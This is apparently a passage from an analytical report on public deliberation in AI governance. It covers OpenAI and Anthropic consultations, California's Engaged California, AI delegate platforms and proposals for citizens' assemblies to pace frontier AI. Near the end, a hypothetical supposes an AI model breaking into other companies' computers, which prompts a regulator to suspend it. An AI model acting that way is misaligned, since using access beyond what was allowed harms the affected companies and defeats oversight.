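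OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that any employee can propose a change and that a group drawn from several departments has final approval. The company says it has made many changes because of public feedback, but it counts feedback forms, published criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs" together, so readers cannot tell how much the democratic inputs contributed. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) likewise notes that the company kept final authority in the 2025 study.

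In the follow-up study, Hitzig and colleagues published the criteria that participants had rated and written for a good answer to each prompt, such as citing evidence from real trials when discussing universal basic income. They also published a shorter set of up to four compatible criteria per prompt, and used the criteria to score several versions of GPT-5. Outsiders could use the same criteria to test whether later models come closer to what participants wanted.

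This test would be fairly rough. Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people, including 297 newcomers, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's average ranking about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers acknowledge that the shorter set also favours the dominant views among participants, that the criteria represent the participants and not OpenAI, and that a higher score isn't always better. OpenAI has published the participants' criteria without promising to follow them.

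### Anthropic's later constitution

Ovadya and colleagues report, citing Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that the company used one of the 75 principles on the public's list from its 2023 experiment to train a deployed model. As far as Anthropic has documented, the public's direct contribution to its deployed models is therefore slight.

On 21 January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes in detail the values and behaviour the company intends for its models. Its authors are mostly Anthropic staff, along with "several Claude models", and they thank colleagues and external reviewers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted fifteen named outside contributors, including two Catholic clergy, one of whom has a background in moral theology.

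Invited reviewers may do more to improve a text than 1,000 people voting on short statements would, but the company chose them and they don't represent anyone else. The credits list no public consultation like the one in 2023. Ideas from that consultation could have survived in the new text, but nothing published links the two.

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* presents publication as a way for people to see which behaviour is intended and give useful feedback. That would be L1 at best, and respondents would be self-selected. The constitution now plays a more central role in training than Anthropic's earlier principles did, according to the company, but the public's formal part in writing it seems to have shrunk. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says the constitution's significance will depend partly on who may help shape it, and that this is still unclear.

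### Taiwan in March 2024

On 23 March 2024, 447 Taiwanese citizens met in small groups on Stanford's online platform to discuss how AI could help counter false information, deepfakes and forged media. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs organised the event with Stanford and National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists four topics. The first was whether to strengthen platforms' self-regulation or government supervision. The other three were how large platforms should use AI to analyse threats to information integrity, to help users maintain it, and to raise standards.

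Only the first topic offered a choice between two policy directions. The other three were based on the assumption that platforms should use AI for these purposes, so a participant who disagreed would have had to dispute the premise of the question.

Stanford's summary lists the questions put to participants but not their answers. Any law on platforms that Taiwan passed afterwards is weak evidence that the deliberation had an effect. A ministry is likely to hold a deliberation on a problem because it already intends to act on it, and that intention would then explain both the deliberation and the law. Showing that the participants made a difference would require their answers, a draft of the law from before 23 March, and a provision that changed in the direction they favoured. The published account of the 2015 Uber conversation does not show that its participants made a difference either.

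### Engaged California

California's exercise is different because the governor committed agencies to use the findings before they were known. *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (California Governor's Office, 2026) sets out two phases. From 7 May, anyone in the state could create a profile, answer questions about AI at work and its effect on the economy, and suggest what the government should do. A smaller group, selected to reflect the state's workforce, would then discuss the ideas in live forums and look for agreement.

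On 21 May, two weeks after the launch, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on workforce disruption from AI. The order requires departments and agencies to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable", according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*. Public input continued until 2 July. According to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026), small-group discussions had begun and a report was planned for later in the year.

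The order comes closer to L2 than anything the companies did because it makes using the findings the default, but it still falls short in two ways. An L2 process produces a finished decision, whereas the forums produce areas of agreement for agencies to interpret. An L2 sponsor also has to say beforehand how it would refuse, but the order lets each agency judge what is "practicable". If the forums agreed that employers should give notice before replacing staff with AI, one agency might draft a rule, another might decide that its budget or legal powers made a rule impracticable, and both would have obeyed the order.

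The early date makes it easier to trace the findings' influence. Agencies had instructions to look at the findings, so it is reasonable to ask each of them for a written account of what it used and what it left out. An even better record would include what each agency planned before the report came out, because otherwise an agency could credit the public with a policy it had already chosen.

The first phase was open to anyone, so it attracted people with time and an interest in the subject. The forums are supposed to correct for that, but a group that mirrors the workforce may have few retired people, students or people who have stopped looking for work. That last group may include some of the people who have lost most to automation.

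### The campaign for a citizens' track

The United Nations holds a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is separate from the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues. Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to put community assemblies and worldwide citizen deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance". Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and Missions Publiques, which ran the mixed online and in-person dialogue during the pandemic. Connected by Data, a campaign group, is the campaign's interim secretariat.

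The campaign launched a white paper in 2026 and held events in Geneva. On 31 July it published recommendations for the next UN dialogue, with practical steps for including a citizens' track. It also scheduled September workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for communities to hold their own assemblies on AI.

The campaign has no formal role in a decision yet, so it is at L0. Success would probably take it to L1, because citizens would be advising governments in a UN dialogue that can't make law for its members. A published record of what citizens in many countries agreed on could still make it harder for a government to claim that its public wanted something else. Local assemblies may have more direct influence if a city council or school board has asked for their advice on a decision it is about to make.

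### Legitimacy without power

Critics of these exercises say that sponsors gain legitimacy from them without giving up any power. OpenAI acknowledged the danger of participation washing in 2023. The business case for consulting the public lends the criticism some force. Ovadya and colleagues argue that democratic processes in important areas would cost companies much less than reacting to regulation, an antitrust breakup or a loss of public trust. They mean this as a reason to share power, but a company could also take it as a reason to hold an advisory forum, cite it to legislators as evidence of responsibility, and keep all its power.

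Ovadya and colleagues call government action crucial but insufficient, because companies have the relevant information, can act faster and operate across borders. They don't want company processes to replace the law. They also say that taking on too much at once can backfire, so it makes sense to compare a sponsor with its rivals and its own past rather than with an ideal. On this view, organisations learn to run such processes at L1. They add that even a non-binding public verdict can break a deadlock among a company's staff or outside partners.

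That is plausible, and it may be how advisory input most often works. But it would be hard for outsiders to see, because companies rarely publish their internal disagreements. Many of the people who wrote the framework also build, study or promote these processes, so they have reasons to be hopeful.

The documented changes are one clause in a deployed Claude model and the clearer wording in the Model Spec. They refute the strongest form of the charge, that sponsors throw the results away, but they don't show that the public gained power. There is no record in these cases of a sponsor doing something it had opposed because the public asked for it. When OpenAI's participants wanted something the company thought dangerous, it refused. OpenAI may have been right, but a process that has only moved its sponsor in directions the sponsor already favoured gives the public an advisory role.

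The charge that sponsors run these exercises for publicity fits some better than others. OpenAI published the requests it refused and its reasons, which an organisation seeking only publicity would be unlikely to do. It also acknowledged that the study's legitimacy may be in question because people may find its automated steps hard to interpret, and that it may have misread what participants wanted because it hadn't checked the final proposals with them. For Meta's forums, an L1 rating and a statement that they inform decisions aren't enough to show whether they influenced the company or only served as publicity.

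Sponsors could give up some power before the methods are perfect. Before the next study, OpenAI could publish its grounds for refusing a proposal, commit to answering every proposal by a set date, and adopt by default any proposal it doesn't refuse. That would be L2, and its safety staff would still have a veto. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a binding commitment can expire, for example after two years or when a model passes a given test. A sponsor could therefore try L3 on a question with modest stakes, such as how a chatbot should present both sides of a political argument.

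The 2025 study also shows why the method has to improve before anyone uses it for higher-stakes decisions. Many participants wanted more tailored political content, and if the results had been binding, that preference might have become a rule, even though the survey never asked them to consider how millions of such messages could affect an election.

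## Whether these tools could help AI rules keep pace with AI

Supporters of AI-mediated deliberation hope it will make AI rules quicker to write as well as more democratic. Rose argues that AI lets institutions gather public opinion and act on it at a scale that was previously impossible. The claim that this would help rules keep pace with AI depends on four others:

1. AI changes faster than the rules for it.
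2. Gathering and reconciling people's views accounts for a large part of the delay.
3. AI can shorten that work without spoiling it.
4. Once that work takes less time, the rest of the process will follow.

All four have to be true. A tool that halves the length of a consultation does little good if the draft law then stalls in committee.

### How fast AI and AI laws move

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the length of the cyber tasks models complete 80% of the time doubles every 4.2 months. Length here means the time a skilled person needs for the task. At that rate, the tasks become about seven times as long each year.

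The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law postponed them to December 2027 and the duties for AI built into regulated products to August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

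In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced AI models. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). China moved faster with its rules on humanlike chatbots. It published a draft in December 2025, and the final rules took effect on 15 July 2026, the South China Morning Post reports in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*.

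| Law | Interval | Months | Growth in task length at the Institute's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Old start date to new one | 16 | 14 times |
| EU duties for AI in regulated products | Old start date to new one | 12 | 7 times |
| New York's RAISE Act | Passage to effect | About 18 | About 20 times |
| China's rules on humanlike chatbots | Draft to effect | About 6½ | 3 times |

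The last column assumes the recent rate continues. METR, the research organisation whose measurements the Institute used, says its current tasks can't reliably measure models above 16 hours, so it is hard to check whether the trend is holding.

AI systems that can do longer tasks also don't always need new rules. A duty to tell patients that a chatbot is answering them makes as much sense for next year's model as for this year's, but a list of required safety tests could be out of date within months. AI develops faster than the law, but the gap matters most for detailed technical rules, which the general public has the least to say about.

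### How much of the delay is deliberation

Suppose a rule takes 24 months from first proposal to final text, and public deliberation takes two of them. Making the deliberation ten times faster cuts it to 0.2 months:

new total = 24 − 2 + 0.2 = 22.2 months

The whole process takes 22.2 months instead of 24, which makes it about 8% faster. Even an instant deliberation would leave 22 months. This is an example of Amdahl's law from computer science, which says that speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took. At the Institute's rate, task length would grow about 39-fold over 22.2 months, compared with 52-fold over 24, so AI would still have changed greatly by the time the rule arrived.

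The result changes a lot if deliberation takes up more of the time:

| Time spent on deliberation | Total before | Total after a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 24 months | 22.2 months |
| 6 months | 24 months | 18.6 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 13.2 months |
| 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 2.4 weeks |

The last row could describe a company revising its own rules.

Advocates can point to cases where listening to people seems to have taken a very long time. Tessler and colleagues open their 2026 paper with the American system for allocating donated kidneys. Patients and doctors objected to the old formula, officials held numerous rounds of consultation, and the new algorithm, which weighs ten variables, won wide praise. The process took 20 years, but Tessler and colleagues don't say how much of that time went on hearings and how much on analysis, bargaining or waiting. If the hearings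 took five years, making them ten times faster would have cut the total to 15.5 years.

A recent case without AI suggests that public deliberation can be short. Wilkinson's *When a Lottery Beat the Legislature*, a blog post from October 2026, describes how 56 New Hampshire residents chosen by lottery spent three days on affordable housing. They agreed on six proposals, each with at least 70% support. The state legislature had argued about the subject for years and passed almost nothing.

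The case partly supports the advocates, because the legislators spent years trying to reconcile their views. If that bargaining counts as deliberation, deliberation took up most of the time. But Wilkinson blames the deadlock on the legislators' incentives, since they have to win primary elections and benefit from displaying division. A program that drafts compromises doesn't change those incentives. It could shorten the bargaining only if the legislators used it themselves or agreed beforehand to accept what a citizens' panel produced.

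### What AI can shorten

The Habermas Machine drafts a statement in seconds, and a group using it spends about 15 minutes on each question. But Tessler and colleagues don't include gathering opinions among its tasks, and a consultation involves other work that a drafting tool doesn't do.

Suppose a consultation lasts 60 days. Organisers spend 14 days recruiting, participants spend 20 days on briefings and expert evidence and six days in discussion, and staff spend 20 days reading the contributions and writing the report. If AI makes the reading and writing ten times faster, the last stage takes two days instead of 20. The whole consultation then takes 42 days, which makes it about 1.4 times faster. If the rule takes 24 months to make, AI shortens that by 18 days.

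Organisers in a hurry could save more time by cutting the briefings, but this would do the most damage when the subject is AI. Alice Siu of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab observes in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that AI policy is so complex and changes so rapidly that ordinary people's views are hard to capture. People need more preparation when a subject changes quickly, and faster software doesn't speed up their reading and thinking. OpenAI's 2025 study skipped this preparation, which made it easier for the company to reject what participants wanted on tailored political content.

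AI can shorten the clerical work of deliberation, though its summaries lose some minority views and using it deters some of the people most wary of it. The time participants need is much harder to shorten without making the result worse.

### Where finished recommendations wait

The New Hampshire residents finished in three days, but their proposals had to wait for the legislative session that opens in January 2027. Twelve legislators, six from each party, will decide which proposals become bills. In Taiwan, the Polis stage of the Uber consultation took about four weeks in 2015, and the law changed in 2016 but the dispute continued, according to *조롱만 하는 SNS?*, an article in the South Korean outlet Pressian.

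*Prove pratiche di democrazia* (Internazionale, 2026) describes regular assemblies in Brussels in which 45 citizens and 15 members of the regional parliament draft proposals together. After the 2024 elections, the region took more than 600 days to form a government, a delay that better software for the assemblies would not have shortened.

The EU's postponement of part of its AI Act is the clearest example in AI law of a delay that had nothing to do with collecting opinions, because the Act had already passed. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. Governments can act quickly when a change relieves somebody of a duty. The EU took more than three years to pass the Act, but only about eight months to postpone part of it after the Commission proposed the change in November 2025.

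Quicker deliberation can speed up the rest of the rulemaking process. If opposing groups have already endorsed a text, a minister may face less lobbying against it. A government can also commit in advance to act on the result, as California did when it ordered agencies to use its consultation's findings where practicable. In both cases, the time saved comes from a political decision to rely on the deliberation. Software can make that decision easier to carry out, but a government still has to make it.

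### Company rules and laws

The case that these tools could help rules keep pace with AI is much stronger for companies than for governments. A company can change the rules for its own model without a vote in parliament, a court challenge or a transition period. The Collective Dialogues team produced a set of guidelines in about two weeks, so a company willing to adopt them could go from question to new rule within weeks. Deliberation might well be the slowest part of that process, in which case AI tools would speed it up considerably.

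The decision can still take longer than the consultation. OpenAI postponed its participants' request for erotica between consenting adults, and the feature had no launch date a year later. Siu complains that small groups inside companies write these rules in private, and faster consultation wouldn't change that.

A company can also weaken its rules as quickly as it writes them. The Business Times opinion article *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* states that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for when a model warrants caution and then moved them as competition grew. The public had no vote on those changes. If a company updated its rules every month with public input, the rules would keep pace with AI, but users couldn't count on any of them lasting.

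In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that regulation covering every American frontier company would be the most effective way to slow AI development, and that companies should coordinate voluntarily in the meantime because laws take time to pass, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). Public deliberation could likewise combine law with a faster process, though the law would still have to pass. The law could set lasting duties, such as publishing a model's rules and consulting the public before weakening them, and frequent AI-mediated consultations could revise the details.

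### Standing panels

Recruiting and teaching members takes up much of a mini-public's time, and a standing panel does this only once. Suppose recruitment takes one month, briefing takes three, and each question needs a month of discussion. Six new panels for six questions would take 30 months in total, while one standing panel would take ten. More importantly, the standing panel could answer any question after the first within a month.

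The parliament of Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. Antoine Vergne, an advocate of panels chosen by lottery, claims in *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* that such panels can reconvene quickly enough to keep pace with technology, and notes that ten European Citizens' Panels have concluded. These cases show that governments can hold panels repeatedly, but not that any panel has kept up with something that changes as fast as AI.

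The law scholar Kevin Frazier has drawn up the most detailed plan for AI. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026), he proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing:

1. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public with 100,000 signatures submit constitutions for AI models.
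2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, checks the submissions for gaps and undue risks.
3. The Council selects three of them.
4. Any company that wants federal contracts requiring such a model has to train it on one of the three.
5. If new capabilities make a constitution inadequate, CAISI can reconvene the Council and suggest amendments.

The fourth step settles the consequence of the Council's choice in advance, which most consultations fail to do. Companies could refuse, but few would want to give up the contracts. The fifth step matters for speed. At the Institute's rate, task length grows about 52-fold in two years, so a Council that met only once a term would fall far behind.

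Members of the Council would choose between texts but not write them, which saves time and keeps out unworkable rules. It also leaves most of the drafting to AI companies and specialists, since few others could produce a full constitution and gather 100,000 signatures. CAISI would also have a large share of the power, because it would play a central part in preparing the briefing, check the submissions and decide when the Council has to meet again. Letting a quarter of the members call a meeting themselves would be a simple protection.

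Any standing panel also becomes less like the public as its members learn. After 18 months of briefings on AI, 100 people may know more than most legislators, and companies will know whom to lobby. Replacing a third of the members every eight months would limit both problems, but teaching the new members would use up some of the time the panel was meant to save. Software could help by testing each set of the panel's conclusions on a fresh sample of several hundred people.

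### AI delegates that speak for people

A more radical idea is to save participants' time by having AI agents deliberate for them. *Habermolt* describes a public platform where each user has an agent that interviews them and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those for which it rates its information as sufficient. It writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the statements proposed so far and may also propose one. The platform picks the winning statement with the Schulze method and recalculates the result whenever an agent or user changes something. It places each new statement in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until that agent reviews its ranking, so participants don't have to be present at the same time.

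This could bring the time for deliberation close to zero. The platform had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, by May 2026. Its developers tested whether the agents' opinions varied as people's do, using software that scores how similar two texts are:

| How the opinion came about | Average similarity within a discussion | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote it from its notes | 0.745 | 766 |
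| An agent hosted elsewhere wrote it | 0.747 | 107 |
| The agent interviewed the user on the topic first | 0.649 | 33 |

In the worst case, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes on a user didn't make the agent's opinions more distinctive. The developers suspect that the agent gives the model's own default view instead of the user's. Interviewing users on the topic restores some of the variety, but it takes up their time again. The comparison is rough, because only 33 opinions came from these interviews, and people willing to be interviewed may differ from the rest.

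Users can correct their agents, but only eight of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through one of the platform's own agents ever did. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the agents are meant to act while users aren't watching, so many users probably never checked. A correction also changes only what the agent does next, so its mistakes in earlier discussions remain.

The winning statements were also vague. Two judge models rated how easily a policymaker could act on them, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 2 means a direction without specifics. The platform's statements scored 2.2 and 1.5, while statements produced by asking a language model once for something specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The developers describe a trade-off between being specific and representing everybody, though the judges disagreed about how large it is. One judge found that the specific statement represented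 agents better than a plain summary did in 26% of comparisons, and the other found 87%. For the platform's statement, the figures were 62% and 93%. If officials still have to turn these general principles into rules, the agents have sped up only the easier part of the work.

Flechtner lists *Habermolt* among the systems built on the mistaken assumption that AI agents reason much as citizens would. He draws on 1,320 simulated deliberations, in each of which five AI agents discussed one of 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had considered, and on 660 comparison runs in which the agents only answered the surveys. The agents were polite and gave reasons, and their discussions scored about as well as human ones (2.94 against 2.98 on a four-point scale). But their starting views were only about a third as varied as those of real participants (an average distance of 6.5 between two agents'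 survey answers, against 18.8 between two people's). People's views moved closer together during deliberation, while the agents' drifted slightly apart.

The agents' reasons and preferences also became only slightly more consistent with each other. They gained 0.029 at best on the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures this consistency, compared with 0.099 for people. The agents did best on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and got worse on contested ones such as Swiss healthcare reform.

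Flechtner also tested the objection that identical agents given identical instructions will sound alike. In 60 further runs, he gave the agents personas based on groups of real assembly members. Their starting views became more varied than people's (27.7), but their reasoning did not improve. The agents adjusted their reasons to fit their preferences, while people in assemblies had mostly changed their preferences.

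None of these agents had interviewed a particular person, so the experiments don't directly test a delegate with good notes on its user. The 60-run test was also small. But both sets of results suggest that a thousand delegates built on a few models could look like a large public while having only the variety of a much smaller one. In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay series from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels object on principle to simulations that replace real participation.

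Delegates might still help show when to consult people again. If the winning statement on a topic suddenly changed, organisers could put the question to a standing panel of people. The organisers would first have to rerun the delegates on the old notes, because a change of model could produce the same shift without anyone having changed their mind.

### Slowing AI to the speed of deliberation

Hélène Landemore, a Yale political theorist who works on citizens' assemblies, proposed a way in August 2026 to make deliberation fast enough to keep pace with AI. In September, she and Audrey Tang argued for slowing AI down.

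Her August essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, says a worldwide series of assemblies would be best but might take years. She therefore wants to begin with an online consultation through the big chatbots, "the only format fast enough", and to add slower stages if time allows:

| Stage | Who takes part | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run consultation | Anyone the chatbots reach, possibly hundreds of millions | An interim draft within months |
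| Online deliberation with AI facilitators | People talking to each other in real time | Corrections and better reasons |
| Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible | Citizens in every country, then a global assembly | A text that replaces or ratifies the draft |

Landemore has evidence that the AI-run stage could be quick. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages within a week. She concedes that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that the models doing the summarising aren't neutral. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found some models more secular or individualist than any society. She argues that the slower stages would correct the early draft, much as later generations extended constitutions that had excluded women.

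That answer depends on the slower stages taking place. Once companies and governments have a draft they can call the world's view, they may see little reason to pay for assemblies that could overturn it. Landemore also compares the finished text to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce and which has gained authority over decades. A draft could be ready within months but gain authority far too slowly to keep pace with AI.

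The September essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), starts from the observation that AI companies can't simply agree to slow down, even when their leaders want to. It compares the situation to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Everybody prefers a share of the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will take the hare. The stag stands for AI developed slowly enough to be made safe, and the hare for the lead that one company or country gains by racing.

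Suppose, for example, that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to a country, racing is worth 3 whatever the rival does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If the country thinks its rival will also slow down with probability q, slowing down is worth 4q on average, so it beats racing when q is above 75%. Anything that raises the country's trust past that point makes slowing down its best choice, without any force.

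Landemore and Tang say trust requires verification and a witness that every party believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access their employees have, which could provide verification. But these evaluators can't reassure a rival government, because the companies choose them and set the thresholds they judge by. Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

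If the assembly could set the pace of AI, nobody would need to compress months of deliberation into days. The proposal also uses public judgement where it is most useful, because how much risk to accept for how much benefit is a question of values.

The main doubt is whether governments value a shared slowdown more than a lead over their rivals. If a government values a lead at 5, racing beats a shared slowdown even when it trusts its rival completely, and no witness can help. Landemore and Tang believe a shared slowdown is worth more to both sides, but the governments haven't behaved as if they agree. Eunews reports that President Trump dismissed the September warnings as exaggerated and that China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering. Amodei himself would not let democratic countries slow down by more than America's lead over China.

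The assembly would also need someone to carry out its decisions. Pacing the Frontier (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of AI companies, says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of the whole field. An assembly could order a slowdown only if those tools existed.

A global assembly also takes time to set up. Democracy Without Borders reported that Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas had earlier proposed adding one to OpenAI's board or replacing the board's appointed members with it. It also reported plans to launch a permanent global assembly at a UN summit in September 2024. In March 2025, Patel and Wilson (2025) wrote in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that such an assembly was still being set up and would begin with climate change. If an AI assembly took a year to reach its first decision, models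 would by then be able to do tasks about seven times as long, unless companies slowed down while they waited.

### What slowness protects

Some writers think deliberation is worth the time it takes. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes the summer of 1976, when Cambridge, Massachusetts, argued over whether Harvard should build a laboratory for splicing genes from one species into another. The city appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer, which heard evidence for months and then allowed the research with safeguards. Biotechnology companies later settled in the city.

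The residents' rules closely resembled what scientists had already recommended. The months of hearings may therefore have changed the rules very little but made people much more willing to accept them, which a fast process might not have achieved. The Observer also claims that clear rules made Cambridge a centre for biotechnology, but this claim is weaker because Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were already there. The board also had time because scientists had paused their own experiments before the debate in Cambridge began. AI companies have made some pauses of their own, but there has been no comparable pause across the industry.

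Slow deliberation does not guarantee legitimacy either. Supporters quoted by Internazionale believe that citizens' assemblies strengthen democracy even when politicians ignore their proposals, because people feel heard. The political scientist Yanina Welp disagrees, arguing in *Why citizens’ assemblies can’t tackle populism* (Welp, 2026) that mini-publics such as these assemblies are not a way to restore trust.

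In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Xiyue (2026) suggests dividing the work between assemblies and officials by how much time each task needs. Xiyue sees slowness as useful when an assembly is working out what people value, but a problem when officials have to respond to an event. An assembly held in advance can set limits on what officials may do in an emergency, and one held afterwards can judge whether they stayed within them.

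For example, an assembly could spend six months deciding when a regulator may suspend an AI model, for how long, and what the regulator must publish. If a model then broke into other companies' computers, the regulator could act the same day under rules that citizens had considered calmly. AI tools would help most between emergencies, by showing a few thousand people each new kind of incident and collecting their views on whether the limits still seem right. The limits would still fit some events badly, since the people who wrote them couldn't foresee every capability. If each suspension expired quickly, the regulator would have to justify extending it.
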